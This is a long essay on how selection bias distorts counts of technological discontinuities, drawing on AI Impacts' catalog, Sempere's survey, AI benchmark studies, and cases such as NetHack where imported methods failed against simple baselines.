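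*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that, when estimates have errors of this kind, those that pass a threshold are always exaggerated on average. The exaggeration grows as the noise or the threshold rises, and it is worst for small effects. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with only a 6% chance of detecting the effect under study. When the result was significant, the estimate was on average 9.7 times too large.

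Errors in estimating the earlier rate of progress also tend to inflate sizes on average, even before a threshold removes the smaller ones. If a gain of 40 units follows a true rate of 2 units a year, it equals 20 years of progress. A researcher who estimates the rate at 1 unit a year will get 40 years, and one who estimates it at 4 will get 10. Both have the rate wrong by a factor of two, but the first error adds 20 years and the second removes only 10.

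AI Impacts expects its collection to contain many minor errors, judging by how many it had already found and corrected. When a source leaves a value uncertain, say between 10 and 12, the group reports 10. This is cautious about that advance, but it makes the next one look bigger because it starts from a lower base. The group may note the higher value if it would make a difference.

Requiring discontinuities to be robust removes many of the doubtful cases. AI Impacts calculated 39 large discontinuities and judged only 14 of them to be robust. It set aside two advances in cotton ginning, in 1747 and 1788, that each appeared to be worth over a thousand years of progress. The group thinks these could easily reflect its own ignorance of early gins. The requirement makes it more likely that each remaining jump happened, but it does not correct the jump's recorded size.

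Van Zwet and Cator recommend shrinkage, which means pulling each estimate toward zero by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. If true effects across a field have a standard deviation of 10 and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 5, shrinkage multiplies each estimate by 100 ÷ (100 + 25), or 0.8. Under these assumptions, the shrunken estimates for results far above the threshold are no longer exaggerated on average.

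Applying this to jumps requires knowing how true sizes vary across series that nobody had selected. Van Zwet and Cator faced the same difficulty in medicine, where published results are a filtered sample. They collected 732 results from 51 articles. Researchers had reported these results before choosing which ones to pursue. Nobody has a comparable collection for technology. Van Zwet and Cator's simple formula also assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, which would poorly describe a catalog in which most series have no large jump and one has a jump of seven thousand years.

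### When selection hides jumps

Selection can also leave a catalog with too few jumps. AI Impacts' need for data may favor fields where people have competed steadily and published results for decades. If Christiano's argument is right, progress in such fields should also be smoother, so the data requirement has an inclusion ratio below one. Suppose it halves the chance that a series with a jump gets in, while the search for suggestions multiplies that chance by five. The overall ratio is 2.5, and the 32% implies a true share of about 16%.

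Long records also have an opposite effect, because they give a jump more years to occur. If every series had a constant 0.1% chance of a jump each year, about 10% of series observed for a century would contain one, compared with 63% of those observed for a thousand years. To test whether well-documented series are smoother, a compiler should therefore compare jumps per year over similar periods of history.

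The rules for measuring jumps also exclude some. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier points, so the first two results in any series can never count as jumps, however far apart they are. This hardly matters for a series with fifty points, but ImageNet had three years of results in the group's analysis, so only one of them could have been a discontinuity. The airspeed series begins in 1903, the year of the Wright brothers' first powered flight, and its first point can't be compared with an earlier trend. If technologies are especially prone to jumps when they are new, the rule excludes the results most likely to be jumps.

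AI Impacts also excludes points when it suspects that earlier data are missing. This is sensible because a gap in the records can look like a jump, but it leaves real jumps in poorly recorded technologies uncounted. Sempere similarly objected that the robustness requirement discarded jumps that had probably happened but left ambiguous data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press arrived in Europe. AI Impacts agrees that prices fell steeply, but found the longer trend too unclear to say whether the fall was a substantial discontinuity. Sempere relied on his own judgment to include jumps that nobody could measure, at the risk of counting too many.

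Even in publishing, selection does not always favor striking results. Andrews and Kasy examined a collection of studies on whether mass deworming increases children's weight. Studies that found no significant effect appeared more likely to be included, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no selection at all.

A closely related bias can affect estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues (2024) collected the size, training data and prediction error of many language models, and estimated how much better the models became each year for a given size and amount of data. They attributed that improvement to better algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some labs have better algorithms than others in the same year, that Ho's dataset does not record this, and that labs consider the quality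 of their algorithms when deciding how much training data to use. The direction of the bias depends on whether labs with better algorithms tend to use more or less data.

If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most data, the analysis attributes some of the gains from algorithms to data, and it underestimates algorithmic progress. But a lab with much better algorithms might beat its rivals with a modest amount of data and see no reason to collect more. Algorithm quality and dataset size would then be negatively correlated, and the analysis would overestimate algorithmic progress. Whitfill simulated both cases, using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues. With a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 produced an estimate of 16.5%, and −0.5 produced 93%. He warns against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed labs to differ.

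Whitfill has some evidence about the direction of the error. In experiments that kept the algorithms fixed, the exponent for how quickly error falls with more data was about 0.37, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 0.04. Taken at face value, the gap would mean that Ho and colleagues had overstated algorithmic progress about ninefold, although Whitfill notes that the results could differ for many other reasons. A catalog of jumps needs the same kind of outside comparison, because knowing that its compilers were selective does not tell us whether the count is too high or too low. AI Impacts' open search for discontinuities makes a ratio above one much more likely, but a catalog assembled from convenient datasets could err in either direction.

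### Comparing conditions despite selection

Political scientists have studied which conclusions about causes still hold when cases are chosen by their outcome. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) examines a claim that repressing organized labor helps poor countries grow. Proponents of the claim had studied fast-growing countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, and found that all of them tightly controlled their unions. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries for repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Slow-growing countries repressed labor just as often, and differences in repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth.

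When she looked only at East Asia, the figure was 56%. Choosing that region amounted to choosing fast growth, because East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 1.0% in Africa and 2.2% in Latin America. A catalog of technologies can be biased toward jumps in the same way, even if nobody was looking for them. A compiler who includes every machine in a museum of great inventions is selecting for jumps if a jump makes a machine more likely to get into the museum.

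Geddes also tested Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign military threats help cause revolutions, which rested mainly on France, Russia and China. She took Latin American countries that met the theory's other conditions and looked at what happened after they lost wars. She found seven defeats with no revolution in the next twenty years and only one followed by a revolution. Her countries were not a random sample, so she does not regard the theory as refuted. But the approach would suit Grace's question about basic science. One could start from Grace's estimated 70 major advances and count how many led to a jump, instead of starting from jumps and looking for advances behind them.

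Deliberately collecting jumps can also be a sound way to study their causes, if the compiler chooses the smooth series properly. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, discuss this approach for wars. In their data on pairs of countries since the Second World War, only 1,042 of 303,814 observations were of pairs at war. They recommend taking all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful cases, because collecting detailed information on every observation would waste most of the effort. Epidemiologists call this design a case-control study.

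The method works because selection changes the overall frequency of jumps but leaves some comparisons unchanged. In the example of 1,000 series, if heavy spending lay behind 20 of the 50 with jumps and 200 of the 950 without, the odds of heavy spending are 20 to 30 among the jumps and 200 to 750 among the others, a ratio of 2.5. If the compiler admits 40% of the first group and 4% of the second at random, the odds in the catalog are 8 to 12 and 8 to 30, and the ratio is still 2.5. But the percentage of heavy-spending series that had a jump rises from 9% in the full set to 50% in the catalog.

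King and Zeng give a correction for the overall frequency. A logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, contains a constant that sets the general level of risk, and they subtract from it

ln[((1 − p) ÷ p) × (q ÷ (1 − q))]

in the notation used here. The expression inside the outer brackets equals r, so the correction is simply the logarithm of the inclusion ratio. It requires the true share p, which is easy to find for wars because historians have lists of them and anyone can count pairs of countries. For technological jumps, p is the unknown that the catalog was supposed to reveal.

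To compare causes, the compiler must include all the series with jumps or a random sample of them, and do the same for the smooth series. The two groups must also not differ in any other way that affects how they were found. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients had also sought care and found the right specialist, so the comparison would mix the causes of cancer with the causes of going to a hospital. Comparing them with people who took the same test and were healthy would avoid this, though the findings would apply only to the kind of people who take the test. A catalog that finds its jumps through famous inventions and its smooth series through technical databases would similarly mix the causes of jumps with the causes of fame.

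AI Impacts' catalog has about two smooth series for every one with a large robust discontinuity, a ratio within the range that King and Zeng consider efficient. But neither group is a random sample. Adding randomly chosen smooth series would not fix this by itself, because the series with jumps would still be the ones that people happened to notice.

When the true share is unknown, King and Zeng point to methods that accept a range for it and return a range of answers. The same approach works for r. Someone confident that AI Impacts' inclusion ratio was between 3 and 10 can conclude that between 4% and 14% of series contain a large robust discontinuity, before allowing for chance. Narrowing that range further requires a sample of series drawn without knowing which ones had jumped.

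## Drawing series without looking for jumps

Drawing series from a list, or sampling frame, keeps the compiler from choosing them because they jumped. If whoever wrote the list also had no interest in jumps, the inclusion ratio should be close to one, and the share of sampled series with jumps is a fair estimate of the true share.

A random draw of 100 series would usually be enough to show whether the true share of jumps is closer to 4% or 14%. A researcher could take nine or more jumps in the 100 as a sign of the higher figure. This rule gives the wrong answer about 2% of the time if the true share is 4%, and about 5% of the time if it is 14%.

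### Fixing the frame

The compiler must choose whether to list technologies or measures. With a list of technologies, the compiler still has to choose a measure for each one, and AI Impacts' preference for promising measures shows how that choice can introduce selection bias. A rule can prevent this, such as always using the first measure in the oldest available handbook on the technology. A list of measures, such as the index of a statistical yearbook, needs no such rule, but it covers only things that somebody counted regularly.

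The purpose of the list also matters. A list of great inventions is biased toward jumps, as a museum of them is, because a jump may be the reason an invention is considered great. Yearbook editors usually keep reporting a measure whether or not it changes in an interesting way. An old list is safer still, because later jumps can't have influenced what it includes. Someone who wants to count jumps since 1990 can use an index printed that year.

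The compiler then writes down what will count as a jump, picks entries with random numbers, and reports on every entry picked. Some will have no usable data, and quietly replacing them would favor well-documented technologies again. Suppose 40 of 100 entries have no data and 6 of the other 60 contain a jump. The share with a jump is 10% among the series with data, but it could be anywhere from 6% to 46% in the whole draw. Readers need both the 10% and the range, because the 10% holds for the whole draw only if the missing series contain jumps at the same rate as the others.

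It also helps if the person judging the graphs does not know what they show. A colleague can remove the titles and units, so that a famous invention gets the same treatment as an obscure one.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Sempere's survey comes closest to this procedure for technology in general. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list on the history of technology, which he expected to be mostly random because the editors had probably not been thinking about discontinuities. He acknowledged that the editors might have favored the English-speaking world or whatever came to mind easily. After reading about each technology, he judged that 19 had seen a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which gives the 24% figure. With only 50 technologies, the 95% interval around that figure is about 14% to 37% from chance alone.

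Sempere's ratings depended on his own judgment, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many of them. He suggested pooling several people's ratings.

His idea of a discontinuity was also looser than AI Impacts' formula. When a reader objected that enough archival research could make any development look continuous, he gave radar as an example of what he counted. Engineers improved it through several versions during the Second World War, and he thought that progress was fast enough to qualify. But a series of quick improvements can occur without a discontinuity, as in land speed records. The 24% may therefore include technologies whose progress sped up without any single large jump.

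To estimate how many of the 12 were large and robust, Sempere assumed that closer study would confirm a third of them, in line with AI Impacts' 32%. That gives 4 in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%. A commenter from the AI Impacts side described the group's selection as a series of filters and explained that, of the candidates promising enough for a full investigation, 32% turned out to have a particularly large jump that did not depend much on the method of calculation. On that reading, it makes sense to multiply the 32% by Sempere's figure, because he had roughly estimated the share of all technologies that would look that promising.

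The commenter also noted that, among the eight technologies both projects had covered, AI Impacts had confirmed three of Sempere's seven big discontinuities, or 43%, which suggested that a third was too low. Sempere replied that eight cases were very few. If the true rate was 32%, three confirmations were about as likely as two, so he took the result as a sign that his assumption was about right. Another reason to prefer the higher figure is that the 32% is a share of series, whereas Sempere counted technologies, and AI Impacts' share by area is also 43%. Using 43% raises the estimate from 4 in 50 to 5 in 50, a small change compared with the uncertainty from such a small sample.

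The other 38 technologies are a bigger problem, because the estimate assumes that none of them had a large robust discontinuity, and AI Impacts had examined only one. The commenter suggested spot checks, but many would be needed. If a researcher studied ten of the 38, chosen at random, and found no such jump, as many as eight of the 38 could still plausibly have had one.

Sempere also estimated the yearly chance of a big discontinuity. Leaving out printing, and counting from 1750 or from when the technology began, he found that the first one took 88 years on average, or roughly a 1% chance per year. This rate covers only technologies that had one, and their 11 waiting times add up to 969 years. If the 38 other technologies had each gone 150 years without a big discontinuity, the rate would be 11 in 6,669 years, or about 0.16% a year. Sempere made a similar correction for large robust discontinuities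 by multiplying the 1% by his estimated 10% chance that a technology ever has one, which gave 0.1% a year.

### The shapes of benchmark curves

Sempere suggested repeating his exercise with a list of events in computing. Papers With Code, a public website that collected benchmark results from research papers, provided a much longer list for AI research. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used it to study computer vision and language processing as a whole, including 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks.

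Only 1,935 of these benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more dates. AI Impacts' rule requires two earlier points, so about half of the benchmarks could not have shown a discontinuity, however much performance jumped.

To compare the shapes of the curves, Ott and colleagues kept record series with at least five entries over at least a year. This left 1,079 trajectories from 654 benchmarks, some of which report several metrics. They sorted these trajectories into three groups using a self-organizing map, a type of neural network that places similar curves near each other. In 460 trajectories, performance grew fairly steadily. In 378, it came close to its final level early and then barely improved. The remaining 241 (22%) resembled stagnation followed by a breakthrough.

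Before comparing the curves, the researchers rescaled each one so that its lowest value was 0 and its highest was 1, and gave them all the same length. Suppose accuracy on one benchmark rises from 90.0% to 90.1% and then to 91.0%, all within 15 months. On another, it rises from 20% to 27% and then to 90% over six years. If the steps come at the same relative points in time, the two curves look identical after rescaling. The shape alone cannot show how many years of earlier progress the final rise equaled, so the 22% figure cannot be read as the share of AI benchmarks that had a discontinuity.

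A large jump can also fall outside the breakthrough group. If the second result on a new benchmark nearly solves it, the curve rises at once and then stays flat, so it looks like early saturation. In the breakthrough group, a curve's late rise may come from several modest advances in quick succession. The 22% is the share of curves that rose mainly toward the end.

A late rise in a benchmark record does not always mean that researchers overcame a technical obstacle. Ott and colleagues point out that a record can stall because researchers lose interest in the benchmark, and may then rise again simply because they return to it. They attribute the bursts in their data partly to real advances and partly to the limitations of benchmarking.

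### How large the next record will be

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied the size of each new record instead of the shape of the whole curve. They began with speedrunning, where people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, because its record series are much longer than those of AI benchmarks. In 25 categories with at least 50 world records each, the improvements shrank regularly as records accumulated. The results hardly changed when they extended the search from the 100 most popular games to the top 1,000, which gave them 53 categories. Compilers of other catalogs could use the same check, since a pattern that exists only among popular series should weaken as less popular ones are added.

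They then applied a similar model to AI results collected from Papers With Code in November 2021, which included 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks. The model measures improvements in log odds, so halving a small error rate counts for nearly as much as halving a large one. An error rate of e has log odds of ln(e ÷ (1 − e)), so cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% is an improvement of 0.81, and cutting it from 2% to 1% is one of 0.70.

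The model assumes that the typical improvement changes in size as records accumulate, that some benchmarks have larger improvements than others, and that chance makes individual improvements larger or smaller than expected:

ln(size of improvement number t) = a + b × ln(t) + chance variation

Each benchmark has its own value of a, which averaged −1.55, while b was −0.57 for all of them. Because b is negative, successive improvements tend to get smaller. On an average benchmark, the typical first improvement is 0.21, enough to reduce an error rate of 20% to about 17%. The typical tenth improvement is 0.06, which would reduce it only to about 19%. Erdil and Sevilla tested the model by predicting the latest improvement on each of 254 benchmarks. The model's average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement.

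Erdil and Sevilla inferred from the chance variation that an improvement about ten times the recent size should come roughly once in fifty. The variation had a standard deviation of about 1 on the logarithmic scale, so an improvement two standard deviations above the typical one is e², or 7.4, times as large. A bell curve puts about 2% of cases that far above the middle, and roughly 2% of the model's errors were off by that factor. Tenfold improvements should be a little rarer, at about one in 60 with their estimated standard deviation of 1.08.

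One in fifty is a rate per improvement, so it must be converted before it can be compared with the shares of series in other catalogs. The dataset has fewer than four improvements per benchmark on average. At a rate of one in fifty, only about 7% of benchmarks with that many improvements would have an exceptionally large one. An improvement of ten times the usual size is also different from a discontinuity of ten years. Suppose a benchmark has had four improvements a year, all of similar size. If the next one arrives on schedule but is ten times as large, it brings two and a half years of progress in three months, which is a discontinuity of 2.25 years. That is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

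The model also leaves out trend breaks, which are sudden changes from slow progress to much faster progress. These occurred in a few speedruns, but there were too few to test a model of them. For improvements much more than ten times the usual size, the estimate depends more on the assumption of a bell curve than on the data.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the work of 96 experts with a panel nominated by 30 countries and several international bodies, nevertheless presents this result to policymakers as part of a broader claim. It says that sudden large and broad improvements in AI algorithms are "rare but cannot be ruled out." It cites only Erdil and Sevilla for the statistical evidence. It gives no reference for its statement that fundamental conceptual breakthroughs are rare, though it warns that the evidence in this area is highly limited. Erdil and Sevilla modeled one benchmark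 at a time, with data that end in 2021. Their result supports the claim that large improvements on a single benchmark are uncommon, but it does not show how often many benchmarks improve suddenly at the same time.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) claims that general capabilities have rarely jumped during ordinary scaling, if the benchmarks that measure them are broad enough. The paper's safety strategy relies on this, because less predictable progress would require wider safety margins. Broad benchmarks suit a claim about general capabilities, but they also hide narrow jumps. If a benchmark averages 20 tasks and the score on one of them jumps by 40 points, the average rises by only 2. The paper accepts that narrow jumps may happen. Anyone worried about a particular dangerous ability would need a separate series of scores for it.

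### The selection that remains in a large repository

Neither study of Papers With Code chose benchmarks because performance on them had jumped, but the website did not contain a random sample of AI research. Ott and colleagues estimated what share of record-setting papers it covered. They picked 20 of its datasets at random, counted 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them, and read 365 of the citing papers. Fourteen of these reported a new record, which implies about 291 record-setting papers among all 7,595. Papers With Code had records from 95 papers, or about a third. Since the estimate depends on just 14 papers, the true coverage could plausibly be from 20% to 54%.

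Missing records affect some measurements more than others. Suppose a benchmark improves by one point every two months and the website misses five records in a row. The next record it includes will be six points higher than the last one it included, and a year later. AI Impacts' formula subtracts the year between them, so it gives no discontinuity. Erdil and Sevilla's model does not account for the time between records, so it counts this as one improvement six times the usual size.

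The missing results were probably not a random selection either. Ott and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that most of the papers missing from the website had few citations. If small advances attract fewer citations than large ones, the website would have missed more of the small steps, and the remaining steps would look larger than they were.

Attention was very uneven too. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. Ott and colleagues compared 20 of the most popular language and vision datasets with 20 of the least popular. The creators of 35% of the popular datasets set up a dedicated leaderboard, compared with none for the unpopular datasets. Half of the popular datasets and a fifth of the unpopular ones had a first or last author from a top company or university. Launching a dataset as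 part of a competition made no clear difference.

Popular benchmarks are more likely to collect enough results for analysis. Only 17% of the 3,765 benchmarks met Ott and colleagues' requirement for clustering. Erdil and Sevilla also required a minimum number of entries and used only metrics that run from 0% to 100%. A minimum length can remove some of the most abrupt series. If one advance nearly solves a new benchmark, researchers may move on before it has five records. But a startling result can also draw researchers to a benchmark, which helps its series qualify.

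*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) reports that a test of whether language models can match verbs to their subjects became more popular after researchers used it to show that older recurrent networks had an advantage over Transformers, the design behind most modern language models. Peer review can then make the choice of benchmark permanent. Reviewers often object that a paper did not test its method on a particular dataset, so researchers learn to use the benchmarks reviewers expect, even if better ones exist.

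These habits can favor some methods over others. Dehghani and colleagues checked papers with more than 500 citations on improving pretrained language models, and all of them used the GLUE benchmark. Seven of its eight tasks involve comparing pieces of text, which suits Transformers. If the field had settled on other tasks, the records might have risen at different times and by different amounts.

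Dehghani and colleagues also show how much the choice of tasks affects which model leads. They took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE that also has eight tasks, and ranked the models on every possible set of four. Six models came first in at least one of the 70 sets. A record series for SuperGLUE therefore partly reflects its designers' choice of tasks.

A random draw from a repository cannot correct for the repository's bias toward popular benchmarks, because benchmarks that never caught on have hardly any results to draw. But a compiler can draw separately from popular and obscure benchmarks and compare how often jumps occur in each. If jumps are much more common among the popular ones, the overall jump rate may not apply to tasks that attract less attention.

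### After Papers With Code

Nobody can extend these studies with current data from Papers With Code, the source of their data. Coursera, the online course provider, reports that the website shut down in July 2025 but that its data remain public. Meta closed it, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), which promotes Codesota as a successor. The website's address now leads to a feed of popular papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the leaderboards are gone. The last public snapshot is still available on the code-hosting site GitHub but no longer receives updates, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code · API* (2026).

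One advantage of a frozen list as a sampling frame is that later jumps cannot affect what is on it. A compiler could draw benchmarks from the list and search more recent papers for results on them. This would miss newer benchmarks, which matters in a field where benchmarks saturate quickly.

In *Reviving Papers with Code*, nielz_r, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, describes an unfinished replacement for Papers with Code. AI agents extract results from papers and build the leaderboards, and nielz_r checks them. So far, the project has covered only "high-impact papers" whose results were already known to be state of the art. This selection is sensible for helping people find the best current model, but it would be a poor source for counting jumps, because leaving out the lesser records between one famous model and the next would make progress look more abrupt than it was.

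Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one long series. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which gives each AI model a single number for its capability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and more capable models should score higher, along an S-shaped curve. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the method can put old and new benchmarks on one scale. The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

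Ho and colleagues look for accelerations by fitting two connected straight lines to the capabilities of the leading models over time, and estimate from the data where the lines meet. They count an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. In simulations with a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that did not contain one. If one in five real periods contained an acceleration and the method detected all of them, only about 40% of the accelerations it reported would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

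With real data, the lines met in April 2024. Progress went from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year, 1.95 times as fast and just short of the threshold. The researchers note that METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, found a similar acceleration of about 1.75 times in 2024.

An acceleration is not a discontinuity. The leading models improved by an average of 0.55 units a year over the whole period, so a single model would have to score 5.5 units above the trend to produce a ten-year discontinuity on this scale. That is about five times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which scored 1.05 units higher.

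The choice of benchmarks also affects whether the method finds an acceleration. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set is probably biased toward areas such as mathematics and reasoning. The break came several months before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models produced much of the faster progress after the break, so a set with less mathematics might show a smaller acceleration. The weights are also partly arbitrary. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions were the same.

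The compiler of a catalog could test this by leaving out the mathematics benchmarks, then the coding benchmarks and so on, and checking whether the acceleration remains. Drawing the benchmarks at random from a longer list would be harder, because the method can include a benchmark only if enough of the models tested on it were also tested on the others, and few researchers run their models on benchmarks that nobody else uses.

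## Finding the domains where an imported method failed

Drawing series at random can show how often performance jumps, but not how often a given kind of attempt produces a jump, because a record series leaves out every attempt that didn't set a record.

The series also omits progress below the record. Suppose the best program for a task scores 80%, and a team tries a general method that has worked well elsewhere. If the method scores 40% one year, 60% the next and 78% the year after, the series stays flat. If the next version scores 90%, the series jumps by ten points, and a reader who sees only the records may not realize the method had been improving for years.

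The management scholar Jerker Denrell has studied the same problem in business, where he calls it the undersampling of failure (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004). He argues that companies with unsuccessful strategies either close or change course, so information about those strategies becomes scarce. Companies also promote managers who do well and remove those who do badly. People who imitate top managers may therefore take the same risks as others who never got promoted. Statistical techniques could correct for the missing failures, but Denrell thinks psychological biases keep people from using them.

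Leaving out failures makes risky approaches look especially good. In a hypothetical group of 200 teams, each working in a different domain, 100 refine the existing method and gain 1 point each. The other 100 import a new method, which gains 19 points for ten teams and loses 1 point for the remaining 90. Both groups gain 1 point on average. But a catalog of jumps larger than 5 points would contain ten imports and no refinements, and the 90 losses would not appear in any record series.

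### How many imports did people try?

If a catalog contains ten jumps and imported methods produced eight of them, then 80% of the jumps came from imports. This is easy to mistake for the chance that an import will produce a jump, which also depends on how many imports people tried:

share of imports that produced a jump = (share of jumps that came from imports × number of jumps) ÷ number of imports tried

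The catalog would list the same 8 successes whether people tried 16 imports (a 50% success rate) or 100 (an 8% success rate).

The 80% figure doesn't even show that imports work better than specialized methods. The other two jumps came from specialized methods, whose success rate also depends on how many times they were tried.

| Imports tried | Specialized attempts | Imports that produced a jump | Specialized attempts that produced a jump |
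|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 200 | 50% | 1% |
| 16 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 25 | 8% | 8% |
| 100 | 10 | 8% | 20% |

If a catalog lists eight jumps from imported methods and two from specialized ones, imports have the higher success rate only if people tried fewer than four times as many imports as specialized methods. When a general method becomes fashionable, people can easily try more imports than that.

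An imported method can also beat the record by a small margin. It then appears in the series but not among the jumps, so a count of attempts needs at least three categories: a jump, a smaller improvement, and a failure to beat the existing method.

### Neural networks and NetHack

NetHack is a text-based game in which the player explores a dungeon of around 50 levels to retrieve an amulet, and starts again in a new dungeon after dying. Enthusiasts have long written programs that play it using hand-coded rules. Researchers applied deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, to NetHack after the method had succeeded in other settings, including Atari games.

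A 2021 competition tested both approaches under the same conditions. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that 483 entrants registered and made 631 submissions. The organizers offered separate prizes for neural programs, which used a neural network, and symbolic programs, which relied on hand-written rules. Every program played a variety of characters, some much harder than others, and the organizers ran the finalists' submissions for 4,096 games each. No program won a game, so the median score decided the ranking.

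Symbolic programs took the top three places. The winner's median score was 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category. For comparison, human players average about 7 million points in games they win.

The neural programs lost even though the vast majority of submissions built on working neural programs that the organizers had supplied. Teams in the symbolic category had to write everything from scratch. The best neural entry's median score was nearly five times that of the organizers' own neural program from 2020. A record series would contain only the symbolic winner's score, so it would omit the many neural attempts and how much they had improved.

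Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, put the advantage of symbolic programs at more than fourfold rather than threefold. The difference may come from how they classified the programs. The winner of the neural category used a neural network for fighting, but hand-written rules for exploring, eating and managing equipment. If that program counts as a hybrid, the best purely neural entry was further behind.

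Piterbarg and her colleagues then tried to close the gap by training networks on games played by the winning symbolic program. Their best network improved on the median score of earlier, fully neural programs by 127% when it learned only from recorded games, and by 25% when programs could also practice. It still scored below the best symbolic programs, and they concluded that scaling up alone would not be enough.

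Those results predate attempts to import a different method, language models. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, tested 14 of them with a progress score that estimates how often human players who had reached the same dungeon level and experience level went on to win. The models averaged 0.69% when they chose each basic action, and 1.98% when they could choose only from a library of 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster.

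The best individual games scored far above these averages. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest score on the public leaderboard was 20.61%, from the best of five games by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The paper's own system lets a model search a complete log of its past actions. In each run, the model played the same dungeon five times and kept its log between games. The best first game, with no earlier games in the log, reached 25.66%, and the best game overall reached 40.8%. Each run's best game scored only 24.5% on average.

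In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) used the game's own score and let models revise their notes and tools after each round of ten games. Over 40 rounds, Claude Opus 5.5 improved from a mean of about 2,000 points to about 6,000, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 to 420. The 6,000 is not comparable to the 5,300 from 2021 because it is a mean over the last 50 games rather than a median over thousands, and a few very high scores can pull a mean well above the median.

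It is therefore unclear whether language models have overtaken the best hand-written program. An undated page from BALROG, the benchmark behind the public leaderboard, titled *NetHack Learning Environment*, still describes a hand-written program as the state of the art. The answer may also depend on how performance is measured. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that a program can keep earning points by killing monsters on the easy upper levels without getting closer to winning.

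### Testing published successes again

The neural programs visibly lost in NetHack, but in other fields imported methods appeared to succeed until somebody repeated the comparison and found that they had failed.

Neural recommender systems, which predict what a user will want to buy or watch, are one example. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, examined neural methods from prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018, when papers routinely claimed substantial progress. Of the 12 methods they could reproduce, 11 performed worse than simple methods. One simple method finds the nearest neighbors of a user or item, for example to recommend what people with similar tastes liked. None of the neural methods was consistently better than older methods that also learned from data.

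A catalog compiled from the original papers could have listed a dozen advances, but the re-test supported at most one. The result applies only to methods from those four years, so neural recommenders published since then would need their own tests.

A similar problem affects machine learning for fluid dynamics, where researchers hope that neural networks can solve the equations of fluid motion faster than standard numerical methods. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard method. Sixty (79%) compared against a weak baseline, a version of the standard method that was easier to beat than it should have been.

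Some of the 60 methods might also have beaten a strong baseline. If every article with a fair comparison was right, anywhere from 16 to 76 of the claims could be true. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers often leave unfavorable comparisons out of their articles or do not publish negative studies. Their review covers the literature up to 2024, and practices may have changed since.

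The most recent case comes from genetics. Biologists change the activity of a gene and measure how the cell's other genes respond. They want to predict these responses without running every experiment, especially for pairs of genes, of which humans have about 200 million. Several teams have adapted foundation models for this. Like language models, these are large networks trained on broad data before being applied to a specific task, but their data come from tens of millions of cells.

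Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models on changes to one or two genes. None did better than deliberately simple baselines. One of these was a linear model,

predicted gene activity = G × W × P + b

where G is a table of numbers describing the genes, P is a table describing the changes made to them, W contains the weights learned from the data, and b is a constant term.

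*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found that a simple method outperformed the leading deep-learning models. *Systema* compared three such models with plain averages on ten datasets and found that the averages did about as well. One baseline predicts the effect of changing two genes by averaging the results for each gene alone. If another gene's activity is 4 after the first change and 6 after the second, the prediction for both changes together is 5.

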